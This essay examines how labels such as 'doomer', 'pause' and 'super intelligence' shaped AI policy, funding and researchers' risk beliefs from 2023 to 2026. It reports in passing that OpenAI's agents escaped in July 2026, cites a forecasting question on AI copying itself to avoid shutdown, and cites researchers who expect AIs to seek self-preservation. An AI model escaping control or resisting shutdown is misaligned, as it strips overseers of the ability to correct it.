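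The two cases are still a poor experiment, because both countries removed the word "safety." Canada and Japan, which each founded an AI Safety Institute in 2024, kept the word for longer. Comparing what all four institutes published before and after February 2025, topic by topic, would show whether the first two changed more.

### Artificial intelligence becomes super

On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or "SI", in place of "artificial intelligence". The order applies to letters, websites and reports but not to existing rules, contracts or grants (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for privacy professionals, that SI has the same definition as AI under American law for now, although Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new one for Congress.

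The existing definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set, which would include a program that recommends films. In the debate over AI risk, "superintelligence" means the far more powerful systems that Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban. A member of Congress who proposed such a ban would now have to explain that it wouldn't apply to most of what the government calls super intelligence. This is one way the new name could affect policy, though nobody seems to have reported an example yet.

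Trump's own reason for dropping "artificial" was that it made the technology sound fake. Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, suggests another reason, that politicians and executives were worried about the public backlash against AI and data centres. Jensen Huang had begun calling data centres "super intelligence factories". When he said "AI" by mistake at the White House, he corrected himself and promised, "I am going to get good at this." Representatives of some AI companies told Lawler they would say "SI" when dealing with the federal government, and others didn't expect the term to spread further.

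Trump asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence" as a new name for artificial intelligence, and 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence". His poll didn't include the option of keeping the old name. When the polling company YouGov included it, 53 percent of respondents preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9 percent preferred "super intelligence".

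The order gives the same technology a new name and keeps its legal definition, so it comes unusually close to changing only a label. Researchers could in principle compare how agencies treated the technology before and after September 29. But *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reported that the heads of several AI companies signed a separate accord with the White House on the same day, so any change in the following months could be due to the accord.

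### What the president said and what he did

Trump's language about the dangers of AI changed several times in 2026. On September 14 he called the fear that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. Three weeks later he announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave America far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

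| When, in 2026 | Official words | What the administration did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June | No "overly burdensome regulation" | Encouraged companies to give the government early access to advanced models |
| June | "Robust, steerable, controllable" | Told national security agencies to adopt AI faster and make sure it has these qualities |
| September 14 | "Hoax" | – |
| September 29 | "Tremendous self-regulation" | Signed a voluntary accord with AI companies |
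| October 4 | "Super Intelligence Force" | Set up a task force |
| Early November | "I don't mind guardrails" | Discussed "joint guardrails" with China, without giving details |
| November 19 | Opposition to "robust regulation" | – |

Policy decisions changed much less than the rhetoric. In his June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026), Trump praised America for refusing to stifle its AI industry but acknowledged that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), the order encourages developers to let the government and some operators of critical infrastructure use a model for 30 days before its release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts.

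In September Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Asked whether there should be no guardrails at all, Trump talked about self-regulation and said the Justice Department and the FBI could deal with wrongdoing (IANS, *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). By November the administration still hadn't explained how it would check whether companies were keeping to the industry accord.

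The president reversed himself twice in his speeches in under ten weeks, but his decisions in both June and September asked companies to behave responsibly. The government was firmer about AI for its own use. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes a memorandum requiring that systems for soldiers and intelligence officers be controllable and that someone be accountable for them. Safety researchers have wanted both requirements for years, though neither appears there under the heading "safety".

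The main signs of a change in policy are the task force Trump announced and the report on risks he commissioned. Events explain both at least as well as labels do, since the July escape, Coxon's resignation and the demands from Congress all came before he announced either.

The case that "woke" affected policy is stronger, because in July 2025 Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes it as keeping the government from using models with "ideological biases or social agendas". Officials who buy software therefore have to follow a rule with an insult in its title. But conservatives were already angry about Gemini's pictures of the founders, and they might have wanted the same rule without the label.

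### From "pause" to "pace"

The open letter of March 2023 asked AI companies to "pause" for six months, but none of the leading ones did. In 2026 people at those companies began to talk about "pacing". *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July 28, asked the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, backed the slowdown that Amodei, Altman and Musk were calling for. In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

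"Pace" sounds milder than "pause" because it implies that work continues. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he wants laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. He also suggests that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

That wait could slow development more than the 2023 pause would have, so the label is a bad guide to how strict the policy is. Suppose a company produces a much stronger model every 120 days, and each model helps to build its successor. In three years it will produce about nine. If it stops for six months and then carries on as before, it will produce between seven and eight. If it instead waits 75 days after every model, the interval grows to 195 days and it will produce between five and six. The company could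 probably get ahead with some other work while it waits, which would raise the last figure.

The new word, "pacing", may have made it easier for executives to join in, because a company can promise to pace itself without promising to stop. But the proposal had also changed, from an immediate halt to a set of rules for everyone. Circumstances had changed too, since in March 2023 no company had yet lost control of its agents in a way that damaged another company. A survey could isolate the word's effect on the public by describing the same policy to everyone but calling it a "pause" for half of the respondents and "pacing" for the rest, though it would be harder to run such a survey on the heads of AI companies.

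Politicians and activists who want development to stop still say "pause", as Bernie Sanders did about his bill. The milder word didn't placate David Sacks, an adviser to Trump. Axios' December article *AI leaders beg* reports that he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which means that companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. Like "hype", the phrase doesn't establish whether the rule is a good one. A law that made every start-up pay for outside testing might be an effective way to keep small competitors out, but a law that applied only to the largest developers would be unlikely to do that. Amodei's outline is for companies at the frontier, so Sacks would need to show how it would burden anyone else.

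### Did extinction take the money?

If the distraction argument is right about institutions, then money and official attention should have moved away from present harms after the warnings of spring 2023. The first large test was Biden's executive order that October, which Joy Buolamwini, whose research had exposed errors in facial analysis software, called "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, privacy, workers' rights and interference in elections. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had once made the distraction argument, said in 2025 that he had been wrong and that the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other's lobbying, despite their reluctance to work together.

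The Bletchley summit is better evidence for the argument. Three of its four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said other international bodies were already working on problems such as bias. This division of labour is reasonable if those bodies have comparable influence, but they didn't attract the heads of government and television coverage that the summit did.

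Internet searches are a rough measure of public attention. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were higher after the spring of 2023 than in the months between ChatGPT's release and that spring's warnings. In a simple statistical model that adjusts for general interest in AI, a large rise in searches about existential risk is associated with slightly fewer searches for "AI ethics", moderately fewer about copyright, and more for Emily Bender and for Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League. The model can't separate causes very well. Bender was in the news that spring partly because she was criticising the pause letter, so people may have looked her up because of the quarrel, which wouldn't show that the letter helped her cause.

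The two camps compete more directly for grants. The Ford and MacArthur foundations, both major donors to ethics work, supported three well-known groups before and after the warnings.

| Recipient | Grants made in 2021 | Grants made in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57 million | $1.83 million |
| DAIR | $2.00 million | $1.10 million |
| AI for the People | $0.50 million | $0.35 million |
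| Total | $3.07 million | $3.28 million |

Most of these grants last two to five years. The warnings didn't cause funding to collapse, but the total hardly changed in two years when interest in AI grew rapidly. Foundations can also take many months to approve a grant, so even Ford's August 2023 grants may reflect plans from before the letters.

In November 2023 ten American foundations promised over $200 million for work on AI's present harms and public benefits, without saying when they would spend it. In October 2025 a similar group, again including Ford and MacArthur, announced $500 million over five years under the name Humanity AI. Open Philanthropy planned in early 2025 to spend about $40 million on a single call for technical safety research. The foundations' pledges suggest that money for ethics work grew after 2023. They can't show which camp is richer, because the comparison is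 between joint pledges by many donors and one programme of one donor, and AI companies mostly don't publish what they spend on safety. Leading The Future, the industry's political group, opposes both camps. It started in 2025 with more than $100 million, about ten times the American centre's annual budget.

As with public attention, funding for ethics work can grow even while some money is diverted from it. Suppose that in 2023 safety advocates persuaded ten foundations to take extinction seriously, and that those foundations then raised their yearly spending on ethics work from $10 million to $14 million. Suppose also that ten similar foundations that never met the advocates raised theirs from $10 million to $18 million. Both groups would be spending more on ethics, but the first would be spending about $4 million a year less than it would have without the advocates. To make this comparison,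 researchers would need budgets from before and after 2023 for donors who had a similar interest in AI at the start. Records of the applications each donor turned down would also help. Nobody appears to have collected this data.

Private donors probably divert less money than the argument implies, because the two camps mostly have different donors. Open Philanthropy's money for alignment research, for example, was never very likely to go to the Algorithmic Justice League. Government budgets are a better place to look for diversion, since one department may pay for both kinds of work. In his letter, for example, Kyle mentioned the Fairness Innovation Challenge as part of his department's work on bias. The government offered up to £400,000 when it announced that scheme in October 2023, while the AI Security Institute gets well over a hundred times as much every year.

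The word "security" didn't create this imbalance, because the institute was already far richer when it had "safety" in its name. The warnings of 2023 may have contributed more. The institute began as a taskforce on large AI models, for which the government set aside £100 million that April. Ministers originally wanted the taskforce to help Britain build and adopt its own models as well as make them safe. By the autumn, its job was to test other people's models for danger. If fear of extinction diverted that money, it did so mainly from the effort to build British AI.

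## Do labels change what researchers believe?

Governments and donors take advice from AI researchers, so it matters whether labels affect what researchers think. Suppose a researcher joins a team called "AI safety" and a year later tells a newspaper that AI may cause a catastrophe. Readers couldn't tell from the quotation whether the label had influenced her. Her new colleagues may have persuaded her, or she may have believed it for years and only now feel free to say so. She may also have joined because she was already worried, in which case the team's name attracted her without changing her mind.

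### How groups drift apart when nobody changes their mind

Imagine two departments of 50 researchers each. In each department, 25 people put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent and 25 put it at 2 percent. One department then renames itself "AI safety". Fifteen of its sceptics dislike the name and move to the other department, and 15 worried people move the opposite way.

| Average estimate | "AI safety" department | Other department | All 100 |
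| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the new name | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| After 30 people move | 16.4% | 5.6% | 11% |
| After the ten worried people in the other department start saying "2 percent" | 16.4% | 2% | 9.2% |

After the moves, the departments look polarised, although none of the 100 people has changed their mind. In the last row, ten people hide their opinions to avoid arguments. Everyone still thinks what they did before, but the gap widens again and the overall average falls.

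Persuasion can be just as hard to detect. If the people in each department persuaded one another until the first averaged 19 percent and the second 3 percent, the overall average would still be 11. To separate these processes, someone would have to ask the same people the same question at least twice, in private, and record their group each time. The big surveys of AI researchers mostly rely on whoever responds that year, so they can show what researchers think but not how they formed those views.

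### What researchers expect

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the last two rounds, which had 738 and 2,778 respondents. Their dates allow a before-and-after comparison. The 2022 round ended that August, when few people had heard the word "doomer" used about AI, and the next took place in October 2023, after the open letters and months of name-calling.

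In all three rounds, the median researcher gave a 5 percent chance that very advanced AI would turn out extremely badly in the long run, for example by causing human extinction. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share of researchers who put the chance at 10 percent or more fell from 48 to 38 percent. The researchers' average estimate of an extremely good outcome also fell slightly. A label that made it embarrassing to predict doom could have caused the first two declines, but it wouldn't explain this one.

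Grace and colleagues also ran a small test of a disputed label. They asked whether society should give "AI safety research" more priority, and half of the 2023 respondents saw bias included in the examples of such research. Including it made no difference to the answers. Researchers apparently didn't mind whether "safety" covered the ethics camp's main concern, though everyone had also read a definition, so the label itself had less influence on their answers. Seventy percent wanted more priority for this research, up from 49 percent in 2016. Nearly all of the rise came before 2022.

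Other changes of wording had large effects. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the dates should be close. People in the second group had first thought about particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may explain part of the gap. Researchers whose forecasts depend this much on wording probably don't hold them very firmly, and a label might sway them more easily than it would sway Yudkowsky or Pinker.

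The familiar labels also describe most of these researchers badly. In 2023, 68 percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. Most of the pessimists gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5 percent chance. Of those asked, 55 percent said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Since 58 percent gave catastrophe at least a 5 percent chance, some researchers must have been worried themselves while believing that other people's concerns came mostly from misunderstanding.

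### One survey's doomers are another's rounding error

A team at University College London asked a different question and drew an almost opposite conclusion. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analyses replies from 4,260 researchers surveyed in June and July 2024. Only 3.4 percent of the 3,718 answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" were about existential risk. The team calls this a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative dangers.

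The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10 percent and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The 3 percent figure for existential risk also depends on how the team named its categories. "Alignment and control" (4.0 percent), "advanced AI" (2.0 percent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 percent) were counted separately. Together with existential risk they come to about 10 percent, or slightly less if some answers fell into more than one category. That is close to the largest single category, malicious use, at 10.6 percent. But other categories could be merged too. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, says in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that nearly a quarter of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Worries about how people use AI were more common than worries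 about losing control of it, but the 3 percent figure understates the second kind.

Researchers also disagree over whether the surveys are fair. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they could foresee the future, and that asking for a probability of extinction leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich complains that the questions come from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Karanam's article opens with AI "doomers" and presents the survey as a rebuttal to them. If researchers start to associate a survey with one camp, members of the other may stop answering. Response rates are already low, and O'Donovan and colleagues got replies from only 7.6 percent of the people they invited.

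### Tools and agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) investigated why experts' estimates of AI risk differ. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of them authors at a large conference, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly."

The answers formed two clusters. Respondents who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that humans could switch them off and that the risk of catastrophe was overstated. Those in the other cluster expected advanced AIs to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and wanted more caution. Field observes that the online debate has begun to turn "tribal", with name-calling such as "doomer" and "accelerationist", but the survey included no questions about labels.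 The clusters could exist without labels, because someone who expects AIs to have no goals of their own has little reason to fear that they would resist being switched off.

Even so, the clusters overlapped a good deal. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent that people generally overstate them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

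Field also asked how well people knew some ideas from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the argument that a machine with almost any goal has reason to protect itself and gather power. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The paper's abstract gives the share who had heard of it as only 21 percent, but that figure counts only those who knew it at least fairly well. People who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research.

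Persuasion could explain this pattern, but sorting explains it equally well, because people who are worried about AI are more likely to read about it. The correlation was also weak, at −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in opinion (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Some of the correlation may come from the safety researchers, who were both well read on the subject and worried. Their published averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered those questions. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came through Field's own fellowship programme.

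Field then tested persuasion by randomly assigning each person one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. People became slightly more concerned on average, but the differences between the texts were too small to distinguish from chance. With 87 people left by that stage, or about 22 per text, Field could have detected only a large effect. Still, five minutes with a well-known expert's best argument changed people's concern so little that seeing the word "doomer" once probably changes it less.

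Self-selection is easier to find than changed beliefs. Before the Harvard talk on AI risk began, the audience's median estimate of the risk was ten times the 5 percent given by the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, who had answered nearly the same question. The announcement had evidently attracted people who were already alarmed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists other possible reasons, including more than two years of rapid progress between the surveys, but a tenfold gap is hard to explain without self-selection.

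### Eight weeks of argument

If labels keep people divided by stopping them from listening to each other, then people who do listen should move closer to agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, tried this with an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the project, which took place in April and May 2023, while the open letters were in the news.

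The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The worried participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by other effective altruists. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, writing forecasts, and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

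| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does humanity severe harm of some kind within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

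The groups barely moved, and many participants said that the arguments weren't the reason for what movement there was. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, since each group could summarise the other's case well. (A reader of the institute's post did notice that the sceptics' summary left out the worried group's first point, that survival requires many things to go right.)

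The sceptics and the worried group still disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements came from different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. The worried group was also more willing to trust an argument with many steps.

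Two readers disagreed about how to interpret that last difference. One thought that people who predict a break with the past must offer theories, while sceptics can point out that nothing like it has ever happened. The other replied that if a long argument fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough. The second reader has a point, but superforecasters earn their records by predicting events much less than eighty years away.

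Participants also looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said they would take such a demonstration more seriously than any theory. But the answer to even one of the most useful questions would, on average, close only about 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the two sides. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was the sort of event the sceptics meant, so asking the same 22 people again would be more useful than surveying new people.

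The result is good evidence that labels aren't the main cause of this disagreement's persistence. It doesn't show that they have no effect, because the institute chose people who already disagreed strongly and gave them team names, "AI skeptic" and "AI concerned". Without a similar project that left out the names, nobody can say whether the names made people more loyal to their side. Participants in such projects often change their beliefs little anyway. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars in many fields about their own collaborations. Only about 34 percent reported a change in belief, while 41 percent gave answers too complicated to classify.

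The two kinds of forecaster can give quite similar estimates for less extreme dangers. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62 percent and the median superforecaster at 70 percent (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). Calling someone a "skeptic" is misleading unless the speaker says what that person doubts.

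### Who counts as a peer?

Both groups in the 2023 project said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds, which is sensible because peers may have noticed something. Labels could therefore affect beliefs indirectly. If a researcher thinks of "doomers" as another tribe, she may treat Hinton's change of mind as evidence about doomers rather than a reason to reconsider her own view. If "doomer" turns an opinion into an identity, as its critics say, we would expect something like this, but none of these studies tested it.

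*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a sociological study by Ahmed and co-authors, examines the AI safety community's "epistemic culture", the habits and institutions through which a group decides what it knows. It traces how the ideas of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety brought several communities together and then spread through career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

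These channels probably affect beliefs differently. A forum can persuade a reader with no opinion. Career advice mostly selects people by what they already believe, because a student who asks how to work on extinction risk is already worried about it. A prize might attract sceptics with a good argument, or it might pay people to elaborate what the judges already believe. Ahmed and co-authors described the safety community closely but chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, so their study can't show that the safety community is more closed than others. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* nevertheless uses their account to criticise a culture that it says drives much of today's research and policymaking.

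The study also appeared on LessWrong, where the people it studied could read it. Writers close to the safety community accept some of this criticism. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that people worried about extinction built their own intellectual world and so left behind academia's problems and "perhaps, some of its strengths".

*Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that machine-learning researchers do little about existential risk mainly because of their mindset, not because they are confident that all will be well. It compares them to journalists who dismissed early fears of the coronavirus as panic, when even a 10 percent chance of a devastating pandemic deserved a headline. The AI Impacts survey results partly fit this account. In 2023, 54 percent of respondents rated the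 problem of machines doing what people ask for rather than what they want as very important or among the most important in the field, but respondents generally didn't think working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems. Another possible explanation is that researchers have spent years learning to do other work.

### Opinions that people hide

Timur Kuran, one of the two scholars who described availability cascades, uses the term "preference falsification" for when people hide or misrepresent what they think because they would face consequences for saying it. A researcher who never mentions extinction because her work is about speech recognition isn't doing this.

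Critch and Krueger (2020) raised this concern in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, before the term "stochastic parrot" was coined. Their technical report mostly lists research directions, but it also describes social conditions that could make a catastrophe more likely, including a breakdown in people's ability to discuss the danger. Too many false alarms could make the subject seem inflammatory, and its association with science fiction could make it seem silly. Researchers might stop sharing ideas that seemed too dangerous to spread. The subject could also become politicised, so that people's views on AI risk followed their political loyalties, as views on climate change often do in America. Critch and Krueger cite a study arguing that climate scientists may understate risks to avoid sounding alarmist.

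The warning about politics has come partly true. By September 2026 people were calling safety researchers "woke", but Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders were both alarmed about AI, so opinion had not yet split neatly by party. Critch and Krueger sensibly recommended monitoring whether AI researchers feel comfortable saying honestly what they think. Their report also shows that the embarrassment is older than the label, since academics in 2020 could avoid the subject for fear of sounding like a film, even if nobody called them doomers.

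The best-documented deterrents to speaking openly about AI risk have little to do with labels. Someone who could lose a job or be sued has a stronger reason to keep quiet than someone who might be insulted. Lichtenberg recalls that Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the risks. Later, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter saying that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies. They asked for protection from retaliation, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

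### What changed in 2026?

In July 2026 many employees of AI companies who had previously kept quiet signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned of "a real risk" that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. It collected 1,171 signatures within days, and the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on August 2.

Some signatories had changed their minds about how fast AI was advancing. Stephanie Chan of Google wrote that the pace had "surprised" her "again and again". Matthew Rahtz, also of Google, had spent three years evaluating what AI can do and still found the recent pace "a shock". Events had also given people new reasons to worry. A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed its agents' escape, which Sam Altman called the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's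 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

But these signatories changed their minds about speed and security, and the letter doesn't mention extinction. Only 76 people left comments, and those who had been shocked may have been the most likely to leave one. Other signatories, such as Dario Amodei and Jan Leike, had been warning about AI for years, so signing doesn't show that they changed their minds.

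Signing had also become much easier. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, as did Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic. OpenAI put out a statement of support, which Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Employees take little risk in signing a letter their boss has signed. The request was also mild, since a person could want the government to support tools for slowing down without wanting anyone to slow down yet.

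John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a reason for signing that fits especially well with the idea that speaking out had become easier. He wrote that the letter "helps establish common knowledge". Two colleagues may both want companies to coordinate while each assumes that the other would think it foolish. Once both sign publicly, each knows what the other thinks and knows that the other knows it. A 2026 letter about military AI from Google and OpenAI employees had the same purpose. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes them as saying that pressure on the companies works only if "none of us know where the others stand".

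The support for Jacob Coxon in September is weaker evidence of changed beliefs. Joe Benton, one of the Anthropic safety researchers who backed his account, called it "broadly accurate". The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes some estimates of the risk that are higher than Evan Hubinger's. It reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown.

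Coxon's post probably made it easier, or more urgent, for people who work on AI safety to say publicly what they already thought about the danger. But speaking out at Anthropic may never have been very risky, since its chief executive had signed the extinction statement in 2023 and the company attracts people who share that fear. A similar statement from someone who builds models at Meta would be better evidence that researchers had been hiding their views.

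A list experiment could estimate how many people at an AI company still hide their views on AI risk. Researchers would show half of the staff four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half would see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "AI is likely enough to cause human extinction that my company should slow down." If the first half agreed with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.3, about 40 percent of staff would hold the sensitive view, and nobody would have to admit it. If only 25 percent said so when asked directly and by name, roughly 15 percent would be hiding it. The researchers would still have to ask staff whether they feared the word "doomer" or their employer, because the experiment wouldn't show why they hid their view.
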